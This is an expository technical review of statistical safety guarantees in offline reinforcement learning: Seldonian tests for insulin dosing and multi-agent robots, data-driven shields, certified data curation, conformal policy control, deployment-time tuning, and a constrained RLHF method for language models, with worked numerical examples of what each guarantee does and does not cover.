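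Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials on one simulated adult, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for testing insulin treatments. The algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, which puts a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate. It found improvements with one to five months of data, though the 2017 preprint reported three to six. A similar algorithm without the constraint often returned policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward also penalised low blood sugar.

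A few months were enough here, whereas the two-action robot needed millions of deliveries, because CR and CF are randomly chosen only once a day. Each episode therefore has one importance weight, while the robot's weights multiply over 10 steps. The success shows that a safety test is practical for a policy with two numbers to adjust, but a treatment with a new decision every hour would need far more data.

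The guarantee also applies to one patient at a time. A test of average results across a population could approve a policy that helps nine patients and harms the tenth. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by testing each person's policy on that person's data, and they later ran the experiment on all ten of the simulator's adults. But if 10,000 people used such an algorithm with δ = 0.05, up to 500 of them, on average, could still get a more harmful policy without violating the guarantee.

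### The toolkit's version of the experiment

Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial for a software package, repeats the experiment with an open-source simulator and includes the code. The old policy draws CR from 5 to 15 and CF from 15 to 25, so its dose for the 60-gram meal above could be anything from 6 to 15.3 units. A new policy draws from a square with a third of the area. The developers fixed the size because the algorithm, when first allowed to choose a region of any size and shape, kept shrinking it until it contained only a few recorded days.

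The old policy is equally likely to draw any point in its square, so the reweighted estimate for a new policy is the plain average over the recorded days whose settings fell within the smaller square.

In the tutorial's code, a blood sugar reading g below 108 has a harm score of

1.5 × 10⁻⁸ × (108 − g)⁵

A reading of 70 scores 1.2 and a reading of 54 scores 6.9, so an hour at 54 counts as much as almost six hours at 70. Because the constraint limits the average score, a new policy could pass while causing more frequent but milder lows. A user who cares about the number of lows would have to define the score differently. The score also penalizes very high blood sugar. If a patient's blood sugar rises above 350, the simulated day ends and the remaining readings get the worst possible score, just as they do when it falls below 36.

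The developers ran 100 trials for each of ten dataset sizes, with δ = 0.05 and half the data reserved for the safety test. The algorithm began to return policies with about 15 days of data and returned one in every trial with about 1,000 days. None of the returned policies violated the constraint. Without the constraint and the test, the same search sometimes returned harmful policies, even with as much as 100 days of data. The tested policies earned as much reward as the untested ones. The developers attribute this to how closely the reward and the harm score agree.

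The results for very small datasets are less reassuring than they look. With 15 days of data, the safety test uses only seven or eight days, and probably only two or three of those fall inside the new square. The test also compares the new policy with a fixed figure for the old policy's harm, which the developers calculated from 5,000 simulated days. A doctor with two weeks of records wouldn't have that figure. The 2019 algorithm is more realistic because it estimates the old policy's harm from the patient's own records and allows for error in that estimate.

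### Robots with unfamiliar teammates

Zorzi and colleagues apply the framework to a robot that works alongside others it doesn't control, as in their warehouse example. The user supplies recorded episodes, the policies that produced them, a list of candidate policies, one or more cost functions, and a list of *types*, or rules the other robots might be following.

Information about the teammates has no effect in ordinary importance sampling, because their action probabilities are the same under the old and new policies and cancel out of the weights. Zorzi and colleagues therefore use the doubly robust estimator, which starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with the records. This model can include the teammates. If it correctly identifies a nearby robot as the reckless type, it predicts more crashes for a fast policy, and the prediction needs less correction. If it gets the type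 wrong, the estimate varies more but remains unbiased, because the policies that produced the data are known.

Their Algorithm 1 goes like this:

1. Divide the episodes into a training set and a validation set.
2. On the training set, count how often each combination of state and joint action leads to each next state. For each teammate, choose the type that makes its recorded actions most likely.
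3. For each candidate, use this model to calculate the expected future score from each state and action.
4. On the validation set, calculate a doubly robust estimate for each episode.
5. Turn the estimates into a bound that fails with probability at most δ/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of candidates.
6. Of the candidates whose bounds meet every constraint, return the one with the highest estimated return. If there are none, return No Solution.

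In the experiments, the score measures *good* behaviour, so a policy is reliable if its expected score is at least some threshold d. Zorzi and colleagues tried two lower bounds, empirical Bernstein and Student's t. The t-bound should read

lower bound = mean − t × (standard deviation / √n)

where t depends on δ and n. The paper prints the margin as t × √(standard deviation / n), which puts the standard deviation under the root as well. With a standard deviation of 4 and 100 episodes, the printed formula gives a margin of 0.2t, half the correct 0.4t. A margin that is too small could let unreliable policies pass.

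In Chain World, three agents move along a chain of ten states. If they all choose action 0, they move forward, and they earn 100 at the end. If they all choose action 1, they go back to the start and earn 10. If they disagree, they stay put. The constraint requires a certain level of agreement, which can conflict with reward. Zorzi and colleagues drew 60 datasets of each size, from 20 to 2,000 episodes, and set δ to 0.15. A baseline that picked the policy with the highest estimated return, without testing it, chose an unreliable policy in about 10–25% of runs, depending on the amount of data. The method that included a test never chose an unreliable policy. With 20 episodes and the t-bound, it returned a policy in about a quarter of runs.

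In the blackjack test, the agent and a teammate play against the dealer, and they draw or stop only when they choose the same action. The score again rewards agreement. The game has 8,192 state–action pairs, and the candidates include neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The method needed about 5,000 episodes to return policies regularly. With very small datasets, it occasionally returned an unreliable policy when using the t-bound, but not when using the Bernstein bound.

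In Level-Based Foraging, two players collect food, some of which they can only pick up together. The task has over 31,000 state–action pairs, and the constraint is a minimum expected return. The method again needed at least 5,000 episodes to find reliable policies consistently, and with 10,000 episodes and the t-bound it returned one about 75% of the time. It never returned an unreliable policy. The baseline, which picks the policy with the highest estimated return and doesn't test it, also returned no unreliable policies from 5,000 episodes onwards. With enough episodes, this approach works if low return is the only harm. In Blackjack, the baseline often chose badly because agreement and reward are different goals.

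When Zorzi and colleagues replaced the doubly robust estimator with per-decision importance sampling, the algorithm returned almost no policies in any of the three environments.

These results show that the test can filter out unreliable policies, but not that it can certify a low crash rate. The test certifies an expected score, so a policy that behaves very badly in a few episodes could still pass. Zorzi and colleagues also picked each threshold d by hand so that only some of the candidates were reliable (only one in Blackjack). This is a reasonable way to test a filter, but a warehouse operator would have to set a limit on crashes without knowing whether any candidate could meet it.

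The method also needed quite random data. In Blackjack and Level-Based Foraging, when the policies that collected the data replaced their usual action with a random one less than 30% of the time, the method rarely returned a policy, and in some cases never did. Random actions make the log more informative about other policies, but few warehouse operators would let a robot move at random that often.

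The proof for the Bernstein bound also has a gap. The bound requires estimates that are never negative, so Zorzi and colleagues add a constant to each estimate, but their proof that the constant is large enough assumes that importance weights never exceed 1, which is not true in general. In the two larger environments, they also limit the estimates to a fixed range. This removes extreme negative values, but cutting off low values can raise the average and make a policy look more reliable than it is. The reported policies may still be reliable, but the evidence for that comes mostly from the experiments.

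### What if the answer is usually No Solution Found?

An algorithm that always refuses to return a policy satisfies every safety constraint but is useless. How often a Seldonian algorithm refuses depends on the problem. In the grade-prediction task, with records of 43,303 students, UMass reports that the algorithms never refused at the 95% confidence level. They kept the difference in average prediction error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, compared with about 0.3 for standard methods. Policies with long episodes are much harder to certify, because very few recorded episodes have any weight in the estimate of the policy's performance.

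When an algorithm refuses to return a policy, the user learns that the data don't support the requested guarantee, which they would not learn from ordinary Q-learning. UMass gives two possible reasons, that the guarantee is impossible to meet or that there is too little data. The user can't tell from the refusal which reason applies, and collecting more data helps only with the second.

Refusing to return a policy is also only as safe as whatever stays in use instead. After a refusal, the insulin patient stays on the old settings and the delivery company keeps its human operators. If the old policy is dangerous, a strict test can do harm by blocking a better one, so a user might reasonably accept a larger δ.

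Better estimators can reduce refusals without weakening the test, as the comparison with per-decision importance sampling shows. According to Zorzi and colleagues, Satija and colleagues (2021) instead combined the Seldonian approach with baseline bootstrapping to return policies that do at least as well as the old one on every objective.

### Approximate bounds and rare harms

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that the average is normally distributed. Their insulin algorithm is one. They defend this choice because their earlier algorithms with exact bounds often needed more data than a user could collect.

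The t-bound can be very unreliable for rare harms, because the bound on the crash rate is 0 whenever the test records contain no crash. Policy B would therefore pass a test of 30 deliveries about 40% of the time, even if the crash-rate limit were close to zero.

The designer can fix this by choosing a bound that suits the harm. For a yes-or-no harm and unweighted records, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the crash rate after 30 deliveries without a crash, so B would fail any limit below that. A general-purpose bound can require far more data than necessary. Certifying a crash rate of at most one in a thousand takes about 1.5 million crash-free deliveries with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 2,995 with the exact calculation.

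### Changing environments

The result of a safety test applies to the conditions under which the data was collected. Suppose a policy's crash rate rises steadily from 0.1% in January to 1.2% in December as a neighbourhood gets busier. The average over the year is 0.65%, so with enough data the policy passes a test with a limit of 1%. If the rise continues, its crash rate the following January will be about 1.3%.

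Chandak and colleagues (2020) extended the Seldonian approach to environments that change over time. Zorzi and colleagues note that this work kept the design of a candidate search followed by a safety test. To be useful in a changing neighbourhood, the test must assess the future crash rate, so it needs an assumption about how conditions change. A steady trend over 12 months gives some basis for a forecast, but a sudden change, such as a new school opening on the route, does not.

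### False records

The safety test also relies on accurate records. Ozisik and Thomas (2020) analysed the security of Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithms and found that a few corrupted records can defeat some of them.

The large weights in importance sampling help explain this. In the two-action example, a delivery that matches the new policy at all ten steps has a weight of 1,024. Replacing one non-matching delivery in a log of 10,000 with a forged crash-free match raises the estimated share of crash-free deliveries by 10.2 percentage points. Ten forgeries would raise it by more than 100 points. A faulty sensor that fails to record collisions could have a similar effect.

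Capping the weights limits the damage from any one record. With a cap of 50, a forged delivery adds at most half a percentage point. But the cap also reduces the weight of genuine matches, so the algorithm will refuse to return a policy more often. No limit on the influence of individual records would help if the same faulty sensor supplied all of them.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also doesn't prevent harms that the user never thought of. An insulin policy that passes a test for low blood sugar may still have another harmful effect that nobody included in g.

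### Language models trained on preference data

Researchers have adapted the same design for systems that generate text. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt and say which is better. Using this fixed set of comparisons, one model learns to score responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high scores.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, score a language model's responses with a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. They split the prompts into a training set and a test set. They train the model to maximise reward while keeping an upper bound on its average cost below a threshold, and they inflate this bound to make the trained model more likely to pass the final test. They then score its responses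 to the test prompts and return the model only if an upper bound on the average cost, based on Student's t-distribution, is low enough.

This test avoids the main difficulty of off-policy evaluation because the responses come from the new model, so no importance weights are needed. A language model can respond to held-out prompts without anyone acting on the answers, whereas running an untested delivery robot could hurt somebody.

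Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the safety test and was safe according to the cost model. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. Because none of the candidates was unsafe, these trials don't show whether the test would catch one that was.

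Another experiment compared the new method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average cost but has no safety test. In single runs at five cost thresholds, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, while the new method met all five. GPT-4 then judged both methods' responses to 100 new prompts. For harmlessness, it preferred the new method's responses on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. For helpfulness, it preferred the new method's on 55 and Safe RLHF's on 30, so the added caution didn't make the new method less helpful in this comparison.

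The test certifies an average score from a learned cost model. A language model that scores −5 on 99% of prompts and +20 on the rest has an average of −4.75, so it would pass a threshold of 0 despite the harmful responses. If the cost model scores a dangerous answer as harmless, the test result includes that error.

The threshold is hard to interpret because the cost model learns only from comparisons, and the probability that one response is more harmful than another depends on the difference between their costs. Adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, but it could turn a pass into a fail. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so their threshold of zero doesn't necessarily separate harmful from harmless responses.

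Their guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts after deployment. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and that prompts that were rare in the training data may become common.

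## Can worst-case models and calibration samples give stronger assurances?

A safety test relies on recorded episodes that resemble what the new policy would do, and there are hardly any of these when episodes are long. An engineer can instead estimate how uncertain each transition in the environment is, which makes every recorded step useful regardless of what happened in the rest of the episode. Other recent methods use a small labelled sample to audit the training data, or start from a trusted policy and limit how far a new one may depart from it.

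### Shields built from records

A *shield* is a filter that removes actions whose risk of reaching an unsafe state is too high. Engineers normally compute one from a known model of the environment. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute one from a fixed dataset:

1. For each state and action, count how often each next state followed, and estimate the probabilities.
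2. Put an interval around each probability, wide enough that all the intervals together contain the true values with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For each action, consider every environment that fits the intervals. Find the lowest probability of reaching a goal state without first entering an unsafe one, assuming that the safest possible actions follow.
4. Remove the action unless that probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the largest risk the user accepts.
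5. Improve the operators' policy with SPIBB, using only the actions that remain.

The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality. For an action with n records, each one extends to either side of the estimate by

√( ln(2/δ_T) / (2n) )

where δ_T is the share of δ that goes to one transition. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 possible transitions, δ_T is 0.0001. An action with 100 records then has intervals of ±0.22, and an action with 10,000 records has intervals of ±0.02.

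Suppose creeping across the last street leads either to the customer's door or to a crash, and 3% of the recorded attempts ended in a crash. With 100 records, the crash probability could be as high as 25%, so the worst-case chance of success is 75%. If θ is 0.2, the shield removes this action. With 10,000 records, the crash probability is at most about 5%, so the shield allows it.

For longer routes, the algorithm works backwards. A goal state has the value 1, an unsafe state has the value 0, and every other state takes the value of its best action. The algorithm values an action by shifting as much probability as the intervals allow towards the next states with the lowest values.

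Strict limits require a lot of data. Even if creeping never led to a crash in the records, it would need about 50,000 records to pass a limit of 1%, and almost 5 million to pass a limit of 0.1%. As with the safety test, an exact calculation would need far fewer, about 9,200 for the 0.1% limit. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and note that tighter intervals may be possible.

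The shield also fixes a weakness of SPIBB, which preserves the operators' dangerous habits wherever records are scarce. Suppose the operators wait 60% of the time, creep 30% and drive at full speed 10%. If full speed fails the check, its 10% is split equally between the other two actions, giving 65% and 35%. SPIBB then improves on this shielded policy, and its guarantee is relative to that policy, which may earn less reward than the operators did.

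### Risks that add up

The user has to tell the algorithm which states are unsafe, which are goals, and which transitions are possible. The last requirement is easy to overlook. If the user doesn't list the possibility that a cyclist comes round a parked van, the model assigns it a probability of zero.

The guarantee also covers single actions rather than whole episodes. Suppose a route has ten crossings, each with a shortcut that causes a crash 0.9% of the time and a slower action that never does. With θ = 0.01, every shortcut passes, because its risk is below 1% if the robot drives safely from then on. But a policy that takes all ten shortcuts crashes on 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or 8.6%, of its deliveries. With θ = 0.2 and a 19% risk per shortcut, it would crash on 88%. Galesloot and colleagues state that they ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable.

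Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do track the remaining risk. They add to the state the largest chance of ever reaching an unsafe state that the policy may still run. With each action, every possible next state gets its own allowance, and the average of these can't exceed the current allowance. With an allowance of 1%, the first shortcut uses 0.9 percentage points and leaves about 0.1%, so the robot must take the slower action at the other nine crossings. The total risk is then at most 1%. They also warn that a probabilistic shield from 2020 can violate safety in practice.

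This is the guarantee a delivery company would want, but it requires the true transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety, which a company with only a log doesn't have.

### Four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield on four simulated problems, with δ = 0.1 throughout:

| Benchmark | States | Actions | Accepted risk θ | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | 4 | 20% | Reach a goal in a randomly generated environment with five traps |
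| Wet Chicken | 26 | 5 | 20% | Keep a boat close to a waterfall without going over |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 4 | 20% | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole |
| Pacman | About 118,000 | 4 | 1% | Cross a maze with two randomly moving ghosts |

They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with a new dataset each time, so the results account for random variation between datasets. They compared SPIBB and one other method with and without the shield. With little data, the shielded versions had higher average returns, and the difference was generally larger in the worst 1% of runs. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With plenty of data, the two versions performed about equally well.

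This is good evidence that the shield helps, but it is only indirect evidence about safety. Galesloot and colleagues judge safety by the sign of the return. Unsafe states earn a negative reward and all others earn zero or more, so a negative average return proves that the policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state. But a policy can also reach unsafe states and still average a positive return. If a goal earned 1 and a hole −1, a policy that reached the goal on 60% of its runs and fell into a hole on the other 40% would average 0.2.

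The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that passes the check. In the random environments, an action that could lead directly into a trap needs at least 120 clean records to pass, and many actions in a small dataset will have fewer. If no action passes, the program keeps the safest one and any others that are nearly as safe. This fallback probably accounts for much of the biggest gains, which came from small datasets, where the guarantee is least likely to apply.

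More data can make the shielded policy worse. It narrows the intervals, so riskier actions begin to satisfy the fixed limit, and in some benchmarks the shielded version of the operators' policy earned a lower return as the dataset grew. On Frozen Lake with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The shield can't prevent this, because it always lets the robot wait if the robot could still reach the goal safely afterwards.

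### Auditing the training data with 200 labels

Constrained methods need a cost for every recorded step, and a shield needs a list of unsafe states. Someone who can supply neither may still be able to watch two short clips and say which looks safer. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, build on such comparisons:

1. Train a network on the comparisons to give each state a safety score.
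2. Score each recorded episode by averaging over its states.
3. Draw 200 episodes at random from the dataset, and have somebody label each one as within its cost budget or not.
4. Take the 15% of all episodes with the highest scores, and use the labels that fall among them to test whether more than a share α of that selection is over budget.
5. If the selection passes, try a larger one, up to the top 70%. Stop at the first failure and keep the last selection that passed.
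6. Train a policy to imitate the episodes in that selection.

If even the top 15% fails, the procedure issues no certificate and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every selection the procedure certifies has at most a share α of its episodes over budget. Haroon and Fleming set α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. They don't have to divide δ among the selections, because the procedure tests them in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad selection only if the first bad one in that order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

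The price of a certificate depends heavily on α. If every label inside the selection is clean, n labels are enough when (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ:

| Largest share over budget (α) | Clean labels needed in the selection | Labels needed overall, if 15% fall in the selection |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 60 |
| 1% | 230 | About 1,530 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | About 15,300 |

Only about 30 of the 200 labels fall in the top 15%. Even if all 30 were clean, the lowest bound they could support is 7.4%. This is consistent with Haroon and Fleming's finding, when they varied α, that the procedure certified nothing at 5% and almost nothing at 10%.

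### Results on the DSRL tasks

On 15 tasks from the DSRL benchmark, the resulting policies kept their average cost within budget on 12. The procedure issued certificates on only four of the 15, so most of the successes were uncertified. This is partly because the labels are strict. An episode with a cost of 26 counts as unsafe when the budget is 25, although a policy that imitates it might do little harm.

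Imitating every episode that was truly within budget also succeeded on 12 tasks, but that requires a label for each episode in the dataset. The constrained methods did worse, even though they used the cost of every step. CDT, the sequence model that continues an episode towards a requested return and cost, stayed within budget on five tasks, CPQ on four and COptiDICE on two. CDT stayed within budget on seven when Haroon and Fleming picked the best cost request for each task afterwards.

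The certified data also helped another learner, CDT. When CDT was retrained on certified selections from the four tasks, all 36 runs stayed within budget. On one task with a simulated car, training on the certified selection instead of the full dataset reduced CDT's cost from 36.9 to 6.8, against a budget of 25, but also reduced its reward from 26.1 to 7.5.

Haroon and Fleming prove that giving more weight to safe actions, instead of selecting whole episodes, can fail even with plenty of safe data. Suppose 20% of recorded episodes come from an expert who always acts safely, and in the rest each action is safe with probability 0.7. Then 76% of all actions are safe, and a policy that imitates all of them acts safely for ten steps in a row only 6.4% of the time. If safe actions count 20 times as much as risky ones, the policy acts safely 98.4% of the time, but over 1,000 steps it is almost certain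 to take at least one risky action. A policy that imitates only the fully safe episodes never learns the risky action.

All the comparisons and labels in these experiments came from the benchmark's own cost function, so nobody has shown that the method works with human judgements. The comparisons may also matter less than the 200 audit labels. A classifier trained on those labels alone produced policies within budget on 11 tasks, but training used all the labels and left none for a certificate.

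### Safe data, unsafe policy

Haroon and Fleming are clear that the certificate covers the training set but not the policy. On a task with a simulated swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, under the 25% limit. The policy trained to imitate them averaged a cost of 58.9, almost three times its budget of 20. Even a policy that imitated a selection with no episodes over budget had a cost of 36.8. Imitation errors can carry a robot into states that the careful episodes never visited, as in the H²ε bound on mistakes.

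Haroon and Fleming therefore also tested the finished policies in the simulator. Across all 15 tasks, they estimated the chance that an episode exceeds its budget at 22.4% for their method, 62.7% for imitating everything and 24.3% for imitating only within-budget episodes. The method reduces harm, but a company that cares about single episodes would still want to know the 22.4% figure, which neither the average costs nor the certificates show.

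### Limiting the distance from a safe policy

*Conformal Policy Control* starts from a policy that the user already trusts, and limits how far a new policy may depart from it. If π₀ is the safe policy and π the new one, the method deploys a blend in which the probability of each action is proportional to

min( π(a|s), β × π₀(a|s) )

Suppose the operators creep at a crossing 30% of the time and wait 70%, while the new policy creeps 90% and waits 10%. With β = 3 or more, the blend equals the new policy. With β = 1.5, the two terms are 0.45 for creeping and 0.1 for waiting, so the blend creeps 82% of the time. With β = 0.5 it creeps 60% of the time, and for very small β it matches the operators.

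To choose β, the method reweights records from the safe policy, as in importance sampling, and calculates each blend's average loss. The average includes one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest plausible weight. The method raises β from the smallest value and stops before the first value whose average exceeds the user's limit α. This order avoids the bias that comes from picking the largest β that happens to look safe.

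If the loss is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and all weights are equal, the average loss over n crash-free records and the imaginary one is 1/(n + 1). A limit of one crash in a thousand on this average therefore takes 999 crash-free records. A 95% guarantee takes many more, 2,995 even for the operators' own policy, where the weights are equal. If the imaginary record could weigh three times as much as the average one, the limit on the average would take 2,997.

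It is cheaper because the guarantee concerns an average. The expected loss, averaged over situations and over possible calibration datasets, is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, relative to its size, when one record changes. For rare harms, the second term can easily dominate. With B = 1, α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.1%, eleven times the limit the company asked for.

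The method also needs the exact action probabilities of both policies, and a stable mix of situations. The theorem assumes exact weights, but these take too much computation, so the experiments use approximations. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic test that imitates protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%. The method kept the share near the chosen limit, and with limits above 60% it found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. In tests on selecting training data, it met a limit of 20%. These results are useful for problems where mistakes do little harm, but they provide little evidence about limits of one in a thousand, or about episodes with hundreds of dependent decisions.

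### Careful tuning after deployment

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accept that the last part of the problem requires some contact with the real world. They train CDT offline and leave the network unchanged from then on. CDT's actual cost can be well above or below the requested one, so their algorithm, PLS, tunes the requested return and cost during deployment:

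1. Start with a pair of requests that is already known to keep the expected cost within budget.
2. Run some episodes and measure the average return and cost.
3. Fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the cost of untried requests and gives a standard deviation for each prediction.
4. Try only requests whose upper limit on cost is within budget. First explore how far this safe set extends, then look for the highest return inside it.

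Suppose the budget is 20 and the model predicts a cost of 12 for the current request, with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 candidate requests and an accepted failure probability of 0.05, the paper's formula sets the upper limit in the first round at about 16, four standard deviations above the prediction. If the cost changes by at most 1 for each unit of change in the request, PLS may next try requests up to 4 units away. By the tenth round the margin grows to about five standard deviations, because each extra round is another chance to be wrong.

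Wachi and colleagues prove that, with the chosen probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every round. PLS met a budget of 20 on all nine simulated robot tasks, averaged over five runs, while each of the six other methods failed on at least one. Plain CDT went over budget on two tasks, with costs of 2.23 and 1.12 times the budget. PLS reduced these to 0.77 and 0.90 times, with a small loss of reward. The other methods had no deployment data to learn from, so the comparison mostly shows how much a little of that data can help.

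The proof assumes that measurement errors follow a normal distribution and that the engineer knows how quickly the cost can change. Crashes would fit the assumption of normal errors badly, because a round of 100 deliveries would usually contain none. Wachi and colleagues admit that an accurate model isn't always feasible and that a few unsafe deployments may occur.

The safe starting point may be hard to find. Wachi and colleagues suggest requesting a low return and a low cost. But Haroon and Fleming found eight tasks where CDT went over budget at every cost request they tried, down to a fifth of the budget. On the car task above, lowering the request that far only reduced the cost from 40.9 to 37.8. Requesting a lower return as well might have helped, but the engineer would have to run the policy to find out.

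### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What it certifies | What the probability refers to | What the user must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from data, Galesloot and colleagues | Each allowed action has a risk of at most θ if the safest actions follow | Chance in the dataset | Unsafe states, goal states and possible transitions |
| Shield with a risk allowance, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | The total chance of reaching an unsafe state | Chance within episodes only | True transition probabilities relevant to safety |
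| Certified curation, Haroon and Fleming | The share of selected training episodes that are over budget | Which 200 episodes somebody labels | How to compare clips and judge whole episodes |
| *Conformal Policy Control* | Average loss, plus a term for instability | An average over situations and calibration data, with no separate δ | A safe policy and exact action probabilities |
| PLS, Wachi and colleagues | Expected cost in every round of deployment | Measurement error during deployment | A safe starting request and how quickly cost can change |

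The probabilities in the third column refer to different things. The 90% for a shield, like the guarantees for Seldonian tests, refers to all the datasets that the operators might have produced. The 90% for curation takes the dataset as given and refers only to the random choice of which episodes to label, so it would hold equally well for a log from an unusually lucky year.

### How often is a certificate wrong?

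Like a Seldonian test, certified curation bounds the chance that the procedure issues a certificate *and* the selection is worse than α, not the chance that a certificate is wrong once issued. The two are related by a division:

Pr( wrong, given certified ) = Pr( certified and wrong ) / Pr( certified ) ≤ δ / Pr( certified )

If a procedure rarely issues certificates, wrong ones can be a large share of those it issues even when few draws produce one. Haroon and Fleming checked this by redrawing the labelled sample 2,000 times per task. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and every one was wrong. It still kept well within its limit, which allows wrong certificates in up to 10% of draws.

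They also derive an exact formula for the chance of getting a certificate. It depends on the size of the top selection, its unsafe share and the number of labels. For the four tasks with certificates, the formula gives these averages over three training runs:

| Task | Chance of a certificate with 200 labels | Upper bound on the chance that a certificate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 23% | 43% |
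| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 50% | 20% |
| Car (CarGoal1) | 34% | 29% |
| Point robot (PointGoal1) | 65% | 15% |

The true error rates may be much lower than these bounds, but on all four tasks it is a mistake to read δ = 0.1 as "90% of certificates are right." Haroon and Fleming recommend reporting the certificate with the estimated chance that one is issued, which a user can calculate from the same 200 labels.

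For a Seldonian test with δ = 0.05 that passes a policy on only 10% of datasets, the same division gives a bound of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. *Conformal Policy Control* and PLS don't have this problem because they always return something, even if it is only the safe policy or request they started from.

More labels help when little enough of the selected data is over budget. On the point robot's task, 360 labels would raise the chance of a certificate to 90% and lower the bound on wrong certificates to about 11%. On the four-legged robot's task, more than a quarter of the top selection really is over budget, so no number of labels can raise the chance of a certificate above 10%.
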